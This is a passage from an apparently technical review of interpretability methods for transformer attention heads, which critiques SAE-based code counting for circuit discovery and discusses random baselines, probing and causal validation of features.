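The "Which" feature suggests a problem for any method that scores heads one at a time. If several heads each do a small part of a computation, perhaps none will stand out. Researchers call this division of the computation attention superposition, by analogy with concepts spread over many neurons.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate such computations by replacing the heads themselves. Their method, Lorsa, trains a new attention layer to predict the original layer's output from its input. The new layer has far more heads, about 6,000 instead of 12 in Pythia-160M, but only 64 of them are active at each token. Each one can write only a single direction to the residual stream, with a strength of

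$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

This resembles an SAE feature, except that the formula includes the attention weights and so shows how the strength depends on earlier tokens.

About 25% of the new heads do work that is spread over several original heads. One does induction only for the word "you", work that is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. If 25% is typical, a list of individual heads will often not match the model's actual computations.

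The new heads can also be more specialized than one would expect of an original head. On "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three of them carry information about the first number. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, one when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

The Lorsa results leave open what the right units are. When He and colleagues compared the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features, Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in the rest. Lorsa heads also share queries and keys in groups of 64, so a layer with 6,000 heads has only 96 independent attention patterns. The researchers used this sharing because performance fell when they simplified the queries and keys.

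Most of the new heads, like most features in the attention SAEs that He and colleagues trained, were rarely or never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention outputs are low-rank, meaning that most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. A very large dictionary may therefore have many entries with nothing to represent, which could explain the inactivity.

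### Why a head attends to a token

An SAE trained on attention outputs describes what heads write but not why they attended where they did, which Kissane and colleagues list as a limitation. The attention weights don't explain why either. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, and notes that even if they do, the question of why the model attended to a particular token remains.

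SAEs trained on the residual stream offer a way to answer that. The score between two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream apart from normalisation. If features are active with strengths $f_i$ at the current token and $g_j$ at an earlier one, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out:

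$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The numbers $s_{ij}$ depend only on the weights, so one can calculate them without running the model. But a large $s_{ij}$ matters only on text where both features are active. With 20 active features at each token, there would be 400 pairs, so an explanation is useful only if a few pairs dominate.

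Kissane and colleagues examined how S-inhibition head 8.6 in the IOI circuit influences name-mover head 9.9's attention to the second name in the sentence. Just eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. Each pair combined a feature for a repeated name that had come before or after "and" with a feature for a name that follows "and".

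The pairs lowered attention to the second name when it was the wrong answer ("When Sam and Elon"), as the label "S-inhibition" suggests, but raised attention to it when it was the right answer ("When Elon and Sam"). So on half of the IOI templates, head 8.6 works partly by directing attention to the right name, not just away from the wrong one. This refines Wang and colleagues' account without changing which heads are in the circuit.

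*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* first trains the model to use fewer attention connections, then applies a similar decomposition. For one head, the features behind the query responded to large quantities and comparisons. The extra training should leave fewer pairs to explain, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the pairs into general rules. They trained a separate SAE on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which avoids dividing features among heads but misses features that heads share. They then looked for pairs of tokens that make the head attend and write each feature. For example, one feature in layer 0 is active when the current token is "then" and "If" occurs earlier in the text.

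They report that around 100 such rules describe most features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. They tested the rules only on texts where a feature was either at its strongest or inactive, and predicting the cases in between would be harder.

Some features also depend on the absence of certain words. Friedman and colleagues describe one that is active at the end of web addresses but weaker if "twitter" appears in the text, because the word draws attention away from the token that would otherwise activate the feature. To check that such distractors have a causal effect, they added copies of distracting words to the start of texts, and the features became weaker with each extra copy. It is unclear how common this is, because they variously put the share of affected features at over a quarter, over a third and a majority.

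Distractors affect comparisons between positive and negative prompts. A new word in the negative prompts, such as "Andrej", can draw a head's attention away from another token and so remove a feature from the head's output. The head would then have a code on the positive prompts that is missing from the negative ones, even if it follows the same rule on both.

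## Does the autoencoder add anything to the raw activations?

The count of positive-only codes would work with codes from any source, and one could also compare the head outputs directly. Agreement with a reference circuit therefore doesn't show that training the SAE was useful.

### Ranking heads by their average outputs

To test the raw activations directly, O'Neill and Bui averaged each head's outputs over the positive prompts and over the negative ones, then ranked the heads by the length of the difference between the two averages. With ten prompts, as many as they use to train the SAE, this ranking did worse than code counting. With about 500, its AUC reached roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, but on docstring it got worse as they added prompts.

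Code counting also uses 500 prompts, although it trains the SAE on only ten of them, so comparing it with raw activations from 500 prompts is fairer. In that comparison, the SAE adds little or nothing on greater-than, where code counting scores 0.832 with fixed settings, and perhaps a little on IOI, where it scores 0.853. The SAE clearly helps on docstring, where code counting scores 0.915. Code counting also works with only ten prompts of each kind on IOI and docstring.

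The mean difference needs many prompts because an average over a few is noisy, and noise makes the difference longer. Suppose there are $n$ prompts of each kind, a head's true average shifts by $\delta$ between them, and its outputs have total variances $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ around those averages. By standard statistics, the expected squared length of the measured difference is:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}{n}$$

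Suppose two invented heads, C and D. C has a true shift of length 1 and a variance of 10 on each kind of prompt, while D has no shift and a variance of 20. With five prompts of each kind, C scores 5 and D scores 8, so the irrelevant head ranks higher. With 250 of each kind, C scores 1.08 and D scores 0.16.

The formula may also explain why the docstring results got worse. As the number of prompts grows, the ranking depends less on how varied a head's output is and more on the true shift. If the AUC falls as prompts are added, variety may have been better than the shift at identifying heads in the docstring circuit. That would fit O'Neill and Bui's hypothesis that heads in a circuit tend to have many codes.

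Averaging can also hide what a head does. Suppose a head's output has two numbers. The head writes (4, 0) on half the positive prompts, (0, 4) on the other half, and (2, 2) on every negative prompt. A name-mover head might behave like this if it copies one name cleanly on positive prompts and a blend on negative ones. Its average output is (2, 2) on both positive and negative prompts, so the mean difference is zero. But if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the head gets code 1 or code 2 on each positive prompt and code 3 on each negative one, so it has two positive-only codes.

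This is a real advantage of codes, but it doesn't depend on training. Any directions that told the three outputs apart would do.

O'Neill and Bui explain the SAE's advantage differently. Some dimensions of the residual stream show large differences across all the heads, and they suggest that separating the two kinds of prompt therefore requires a non-linear step, which the SAE provides. A simpler fix would be to divide each dimension by its usual spread before measuring the length of the mean difference. The mean-difference ranking also favours heads with large outputs, whereas a code depends mostly on an output's direction. Dividing each head's difference by the spread of its outputs could correct for this. Without these corrections the ranking is a weak baseline, so beating it is little evidence that the SAE adds anything to the raw activations.

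### What can an SAE learn from ten prompts?

The SAE doesn't necessarily have to capture the difference between positive and negative prompts to reconstruct its input well, although O'Neill and Bui say it does. It is trained without labels, and the reconstruction loss depends on how large a variation is, not on whether it is related to the task. Each head contributes only ten of the 1,440 training vectors, and those ten come from prompts with nearly the same wording. Most of the variation is therefore probably between heads, so the SAE can reduce its loss a lot just by telling the heads apart.

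Ten training prompts also cover little of the task. They contain at most 25 different names for IOI and at most ten of the 97 possible start years for greater-than. The SAE can't learn a feature for a name that isn't in its training data. When a new name appears in one of the other 490 prompts, the code is whichever direction the head output happens to extend furthest along.

The best threshold for IOI implies that the top head has at least 35 positive-only codes. The SAE trains on only five positive prompts, which can give a head at most five codes, so at least 30 of the 35 must come from prompts outside the training data. The SAE presumably either learned the features in those codes for other heads or left them close to their random starting directions. The dictionary therefore seems to work more as a set of directions fine enough to give different outputs different codes than as a list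 of learned concepts.

This would also fit the fall in AUC on IOI and greater-than when O'Neill and Bui trained the SAE on more prompts. (AUC didn't fall on docstring, but it was already close to its maximum with ten prompts.) It may have fallen because a better-trained SAE uses the same feature for similar outputs on both kinds of prompt, which leaves fewer positive-only codes. Counting the codes each SAE uses would help test this.

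O'Neill and Bui also used the labels to train the SAE, adding a loss term that pushes the features of positive and negative prompts apart. They tried several strengths of this term on IOI, and the rankings seemed to get worse.

The codes may also mostly record whether a head's output is strong enough to activate any feature. O'Neill and Bui report an average of 0.56 non-zero activations on positive prompts and 0.42 on negative ones. If these figures count active features per head, as the wording suggests, a head has no active feature in at least 44% of positive cases and 58% of negative ones. Its feature strengths are then all zero, and standard software usually returns the first index as the code. In that case, the most useful thing the SAE learns might be how strong an output must be to activate a feature.

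### SAEs with random parts

Researchers have asked the same question about much larger SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that keep some of their random starting weights:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which means an angle of at most 37 degrees.
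- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the decoder and the thresholds for activating a feature change.

They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text. The activations came from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, not from attention heads. They then used three common tests:

- For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Guessing gives 0.5.
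- For sparse probing, the experimenter picks the feature whose average strength differs most between texts with and without some concept, and trains a classifier on that feature alone.
- For causal editing, the experimenter changes feature strengths so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained ones. But the partly random scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline does well on every measure. The table covers one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

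| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested trained SAEs against random baselines across models, layers and designs, with three seeds each. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so it is an exaggeration to say that the baselines match them. The other comparisons aren't good evidence of equality, since tests with three seeds can detect only fairly large gaps.

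Training can also change the soft-frozen decoder's directions substantially, so they aren't purely random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64, which is better evidence that these scores don't require well-placed directions.

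For code counting, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because a code depends only on the encoder. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on every measure in the table, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. But it scored 0.64 on sparse probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sparse probing, like code counting, looks for features that differ between two sets of texts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Their dictionary for Gemma has 73,728 features, and such chance matches are much less likely in a dictionary of 200.

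They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, some common and some rare. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every vector, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

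Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. But the result depends heavily on the design, and none of the four designs used the plain sparsity penalty that O'Neill and Bui use. The test also matters more for large SAEs, such as those of Kissane and colleagues, since a dictionary with 200 entries couldn't hold thousands of features anyway.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they also replaced the token embeddings, the vectors that tokens start from, and in another they kept them. They also tested Pythia's weights from before training. As a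 control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

SAEs were trained on the residual stream at several layers of each model, using 100 million tokens, and 100 features were sampled from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

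Features in the randomised models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". A random network still gives different outputs for different tokens, and a feature that is active on a single token is easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. Only the trained models had features that were both active on many tokens and easy to explain.

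Code counting could have the same problem, because its positive and negative prompts contain different words. Even in GPT-2 with random weights, replacing "Elon" with "Andrej" would change the head outputs, and probably some of the codes.

Neither paper concludes that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. This seems right. A feature may be meaningful even if a random baseline gets the same score, but then the score can't show it. For example, Kissane and colleagues found features for repeated names next to "and", and confirmed the pattern by changing the prompts, without relying on the SAE. An AUC against a reference circuit is also a score, so it needs a random baseline too.

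### SAE features against simple averages on IOI

The evidence closest to code counting is in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, where Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the raw activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. They call the results supervised features.

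To change the answer from "Sam" to "Mary", say, they subtracted the feature for "Sam" from the activation and added the one for "Mary":

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{Sam}} + u_{\text{Mary}}$$

They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did with an activation from a prompt whose answer was "Mary". The supervised edits passed this check more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested.

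When labels are available, simple averages of raw activations beat both SAEs trained on IOI prompts and SAEs trained on web text on the IOI task. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts could change which name comes first and, to a small extent, the answer, but this meant changing more features than the supervised edits did. Those trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, though, and a follow-up by Makelov, cited by Heap and colleagues, is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*.

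Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on IOI prompts with random, frozen decoder directions. These performed much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, and about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. So learned directions do help in the IOI circuit, at least for editing. This result conflicts less with Korznikov and colleagues' than it seems to. Enough random directions can produce almost any change, but the edits here could change at most six features, which is rarely enough.

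In the queries of name-mover head 10.0, the SAEs learned features for many of the answer names but few for the repeated names, although both affect the model's output about equally. The supervised features for the answer names were slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. These findings suggest two problems for codes. The SAE may not learn the weaker of two signals, and even if it does, the code could hide that signal because it keeps only the most active feature.

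The SAEs also tended to split a binary attribute, such as which name comes first, into many features with no clear meaning. A head that carried only a binary signal could then have many positive-only codes and rank higher in code counting than a head whose signal the SAE hadn't split.

### Other seeds and random directions

An SAE's features also depend on the random weights it starts from. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Code counting's AUC varies little between runs on IOI and docstring. If the features differ between those runs, the particular features may not matter much. However, two runs can have the same AUC and still flag different heads, so it would be worth comparing each head's count across seeds.

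The most direct test of the SAE would be to replace its learned directions with 200 random unit vectors. The code for a head output would be the index of the vector on which it has the largest projection, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. The mean-difference ranking can't replace this test because it removes the codes as well as the training.

Codes based on random directions would still carry information. Similar outputs tend to have the same code, so a change of code is a sign that the output has changed. Locality-sensitive hashing uses this principle to find similar items quickly. In 768 dimensions, the best of 200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with a given output, which is too low to suggest that the direction represents a concept. The count can still use these codes because it only requires them to differ between prompts.

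A fair test of trained codes against random ones needs two versions, one in which every head always has a code and one that keeps the trained SAE's thresholds for activating a feature. Otherwise, a gap between them might come from the thresholds and not the directions. With only 72,000 vectors to encode, one could repeat the test with a hundred sets of random directions to see how much the AUC varies.

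Makelov and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues ran experiments close to this test with frozen SAEs, but neither group used them to rank heads. If random codes reached an AUC of about 0.85 on IOI, training would add nothing to the ranking there, and the codes would just be a low-compute way to measure how much a head's output changes between prompts. The results on training-set size make this fairly plausible, but the poor performance of Makelov and colleagues' frozen SAEs is the best reason to expect that trained codes would rank heads better than random ones.

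Varied codes alone are probably not enough to identify the heads involved in a task. O'Neill and Bui also ranked pairs of heads by the entropy of their joint codes on positive prompts, which is high when a pair uses many combinations of codes about equally often. The AUC never exceeded 0.50, so much of the useful information probably comes from the comparison with negative prompts.

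## Does a task-specific code show that a head computes the task?

Suppose that a head has several positive-only codes and that neither chance nor a flaw in the prompts explains them. A simple argument then supports something weaker than the claim that the head computes part of the task. This argument is the best reason to take codes seriously.

### A head can act only through its output

A head affects the rest of the model only through the vectors it adds to the residual stream. Take a positive prompt $x^+$ and a negative prompt $x^-$ with the same number of tokens, as all of O'Neill and Bui's prompts for a task have. Let $m$ be some score of the model's answer. Patching the head's outputs $h$ from $x^-$ into the run on $x^+$ changes this score by:

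$$\text{effect} = m\bigl(x^+;\ h \leftarrow h(x^-)\bigr) - m(x^+)$$

A head can mediate the difference in the model's behaviour only if its output differs between the two prompts at some token. If the output is the same at every token, the replacement changes nothing, so the effect is zero whatever $m$ measures.

Checking this condition takes little compute because one run per prompt gives the outputs of all the heads at once. A patching sweep like Wang and colleagues' takes more than 57,000 runs for 144 heads. Patching only the 40 heads that code counting flags for IOI would take about 16,000.

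The argument also has an approximate version. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the head's output at token $i$, meaning how steeply $m$ responds to small changes there. By the linear approximation that EAP uses:

$$|\text{effect}| \lesssim \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert h_i(x^-) - h_i(x^+) \rVert$$

Small changes in a head's output tend to have small effects, but not always, because the effect also depends on the gradient. If the output shifts by 0.2 at a single token and the gradient has length 0.5, the effect is at most about 0.1. With a gradient of length 5, the same shift could have an effect of 1.

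O'Neill and Bui consider it a fundamental advantage that their method doesn't require choosing $m$. This choice can cause trouble for other methods. EAP, for example, can't use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every connection would score zero. Codes avoid this problem. They also have no sign, so a head that lowers the right answer's logit can rank as high as one that raises it. This helps explain how the method found the negative name-mover heads.

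*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a more recent defence of comparing SAE features between conditions. It compares the features a model uses when making a prediction with those it uses when writing out intermediate steps in chain-of-thought reasoning. Encoding both with one shared SAE makes them directly comparable, and sparsity is supposed to make any overlap meaningful. Code counting also uses one SAE for both kinds of prompt, so the argument about comparability applies to it too. But the paper also recommends SAEs because one can ablate individual features to test their effects, and it treats the comparison as a starting point for such causal tests.

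### From outputs to codes

A positive-only code does show that the head's output on a positive prompt with that code differed from its output on every negative prompt. The encoder always gives the same code for the same averaged vector, so identical outputs would have produced identical codes.

A head without positive-only codes may still mediate the difference, which makes codes less useful as a screen. The necessary condition concerns the head's output at every token, while a code depends only on the average output and keeps only its most active feature. The argument about outputs therefore doesn't justify dropping such a head from further testing.

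Comparing the raw outputs token by token would avoid that risk, but it would exclude very few heads. In IOI prompts, nearly every head receives somewhat different inputs from the changed name onwards, so its outputs will almost never match exactly. A useful screen has to ignore small changes, but which changes are small enough to ignore depends on the gradient of a task metric, and a method without a metric has no such gradient.

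Even a large change in a head's code doesn't show that the head did anything for the task. The head may have copied a difference that an earlier head produced, written information that no later component reads, or responded to a new name or year. Conversely, a head that is active on both kinds of prompt can be essential to the task yet show no change.

### Four invented heads

A toy model makes these cases concrete. Its task is to complete sentences like the Elon one, and it has four heads:

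- The detector writes 1 at the second "Elon" if the name has occurred before, and 0 if it hasn't.
- The relay copies the detector's number to the final token.
- The ignored head also copies the detector's number to the final token, but in a direction that no later component reads.
- The shared head writes 1 at the final token whenever the next word should be a name.

The last layer multiplies the relay's number by the shared head's number and by 4 to get the logit difference. On a positive prompt, the difference is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Suppose also that the SAE assigns different codes to outputs of 0 and 1.

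| Head | Output on positive / negative prompts | Positive-only code? | Fall in logit difference if set to zero | Fall if replaced with negative-prompt output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 / 0 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Relay | 1 / 0 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Ignored | 1 / 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 1 / 1 | No | 4 | 0 |

Selecting heads by their codes picks out the ignored head, which has no effect on the answer, and misses the shared head, which the model needs to answer. Setting heads to zero identifies both correctly. Patching in outputs from the negative prompt correctly shows no effect for the ignored head, but it also shows no effect for the shared head, as the argument about outputs implies.

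The two interventions give different results for the shared head because zeroing tests whether the model needs the head on positive prompts, while patching tests whether the head accounts for the difference between positive and negative prompts. Codes could help answer only the second question.

None of the three tests distinguishes the detector from the relay, since their rows in the table are identical. Only the detector computes whether a name repeats, while the relay would copy whatever number it received. To tell them apart, one could swap the detector's output and check whether the relay's output changes with it.

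Heads that relay information are common in the reference circuits. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on information produced by the duplicate-token and induction heads. The greater-than circuit from Hanna and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its attention heads only pass on the start year, so even a method that recovered them perfectly would not have found a head that compares two years.

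### Four separate claims

The phrase "this head is involved in the task" can mean at least four things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail even if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| The output differs between the two kinds of prompt | A comparison of outputs | – |
| The output carries information about the task | Predicting the kind of prompt from the output, on new prompts | The output tracks a name that is equally common in both sets |
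| The model uses this information | Changing the output and measuring the answer | No later component reads it |
| The head performs a named operation | Predicting the output from the head's inputs on new kinds of text | The head copies a result from another head |

A positive-only code shows that the head's output differs between the positive and negative examples. It suggests that the output carries information about the task but doesn't prove it, because a rare code can be positive-only by chance. The code is at best indirect evidence of whether the model uses that information and what operation the head performs.

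*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of slip an estimand/claim mismatch, meaning that researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. Its example is reporting that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations as evidence that the network computes the concept. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

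O'Neill and Bui come close to making the same mistake. They hypothesise that the SAE's representations will signal when a head is "engaged in specific computations", which jumps from the first claim to the last. Their patching test gives some evidence about whether the model uses the information, but only for the flagged heads as a group, which could include a head that the model ignores. They also acknowledge that codes may be hard to interpret, and leave mapping them to understandable behaviours to future work.

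Researchers in other fields have separated the steps more carefully. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies three checks, in order, to SAE features from a physics model. A feature must first be associated with a concept, including on data not used to select the feature. It must then be selective for that concept. The researchers then intervene on the feature and call it causal only if the effect is large, specific to the concept and greater than the effects of matched controls.

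Code counting uses the same 500 prompts to decide which codes are positive-only and to compute the score, so it has no separate data for checking the codes. It would be easy to select codes on half of the prompts and check them on the other half, where a code that had occurred once by luck would rarely occur again.

Interventions are also an imperfect guide to which heads the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that predictive methods such as probing and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data, while causal methods suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone. Removing a head that the model normally uses may then have little effect because other heads can take over, as the backup heads do in IOI.

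### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Long before anyone applied SAEs to attention heads, researchers were debating whether models use the information they encode. That debate concerned probing classifiers, or probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property.

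Counting codes is closely related to probing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes methods that cluster activations and infer a property from the cluster as probes without trained parameters. A code also assigns each head output to a group, although an SAE has to learn the groups first. Belinkov's main concern about causation applies to both methods, because they analyse activations separately from the model and the results don't depend on what the model does with them.

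Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read information from a network's activations even when that information couldn't help with the network's task. They trained small sentence encoders, older networks that weren't transformers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one encoder's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

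Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which had been shaped by earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In another experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The networks didn't need the "c" for the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance.

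Attention heads probably carry unused information for similar reasons. The residual stream contains information about each token from the start, so a head can easily pick up "Andrej" whether or not a later component needs it. GPT-2 also learned to predict all kinds of text, so a head might detect repeated names because this helps predict pronouns in other text, and write the same signal on IOI prompts even if no later component uses it there.

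Heads may encode less irrelevant information than whole layers do. Ravichander and colleagues found that smaller networks encoded less of it while doing the main task equally well, and a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 numbers for its mixture of values. That is still enough room for a signal that a name repeats, which needs very little.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting information from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction $w$ that it relied on. For a single direction of length 1, the edited activation is

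$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

They then trained a new probe on the edited activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They measured how well BERT predicted words from the resulting activations and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

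| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries quite accurately, but removing them did no harm. Removing parts of speech did a great deal.

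The result for phrase boundaries is a little weaker than it looks. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removals did less damage, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries. They removed the information only just before the final prediction step, and they suggest that BERT might use the boundaries earlier. The safest conclusion is that how easily a property can be read from the model is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it at that point. They found no correlation between the two across six properties, although with so few data points only a very strong correlation would be detectable.

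Belinkov also describes evidence that probes can find information a model uses. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a subject was singular or plural. When they used the probe to adjust the activations, the model got better at examples designed to test subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more a model's predictions tended to follow it.

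If information is readable from a head's output, that is reasonable evidence that the model uses it, but the strength of the evidence varies from property to property. The absence of information is more decisive. Elazar and colleagues point out that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance, and Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. This reasoning again treats readability as a necessary condition for use, and it has the same weakness, because a simple probe can miss information that a later layer could extract. A code is cruder than most probes and will miss more.

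Recent work suggests that SAEs have more active features than influential ones. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. As the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to about a million features, the number that were active at least occasionally rose 15.6-fold, but the number with an estimated effect above a fixed threshold rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427.

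The comparison shows that activity on some text is poor evidence that a feature has much effect of its own. The other features may still be useful, though. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest SAE would pass, and a larger SAE may split one influential feature into several narrow ones, each with an effect too small to count.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim about a feature requires intervening on it and measuring what changes. It also cites evidence that searching for features by when they are active misses some that have the desired effect on the output.

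### What a readable label leaves open

Knowing what a code's feature represents would not show that the head computes it. In the toy model, the relay's feature would have the same label as the detector's. A feature that is active exactly when a name repeats, for example, could belong to a head that detects repeated names or to one that only relays the result.

In O'Neill and Bui's analysis of greater-than prompts, the main patterns in some individual heads' SAE activations separated low start years from high ones, and prompts from about the same decade often had nearly the same values on those patterns. A head that only passes on the start year, as the heads in this circuit seem to do, would produce the same result, so it would be easy to mislabel such a head "compares years".

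Labels can also be wrong about what makes a feature active. Researchers usually choose a label by looking at where the feature is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an image-model feature labelled "Despair" that was most active on a patch of background floor. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Attention also moves information between tokens in a language model, so the token where a head's feature is active may not be the one that made it active.

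Another way to label a feature is to match its direction in the dictionary to a known concept, but a good match doesn't guarantee that the feature responds to that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model whose true features he knew. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features were never active when the true feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 weren't. He found the same problem in one of seven matched features in GPT-2 small. This evidence comes from very few features, and a code can't fail in exactly this way if it comes from a feature that was active. Still, the results suggest checking what activates a feature before naming the code after the feature's direction.

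A label is more useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* derives a feature's role, including which input tokens it responds to and which next tokens it promotes, from the model's weights, then tests the predicted effects by intervening. An equivalent test for a head would require describing its operation precisely enough to predict its output on text unlike the original prompts. For example, a head that detects any repeated name should also detect one in a guest list or a film script.

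### How the head chose where to attend

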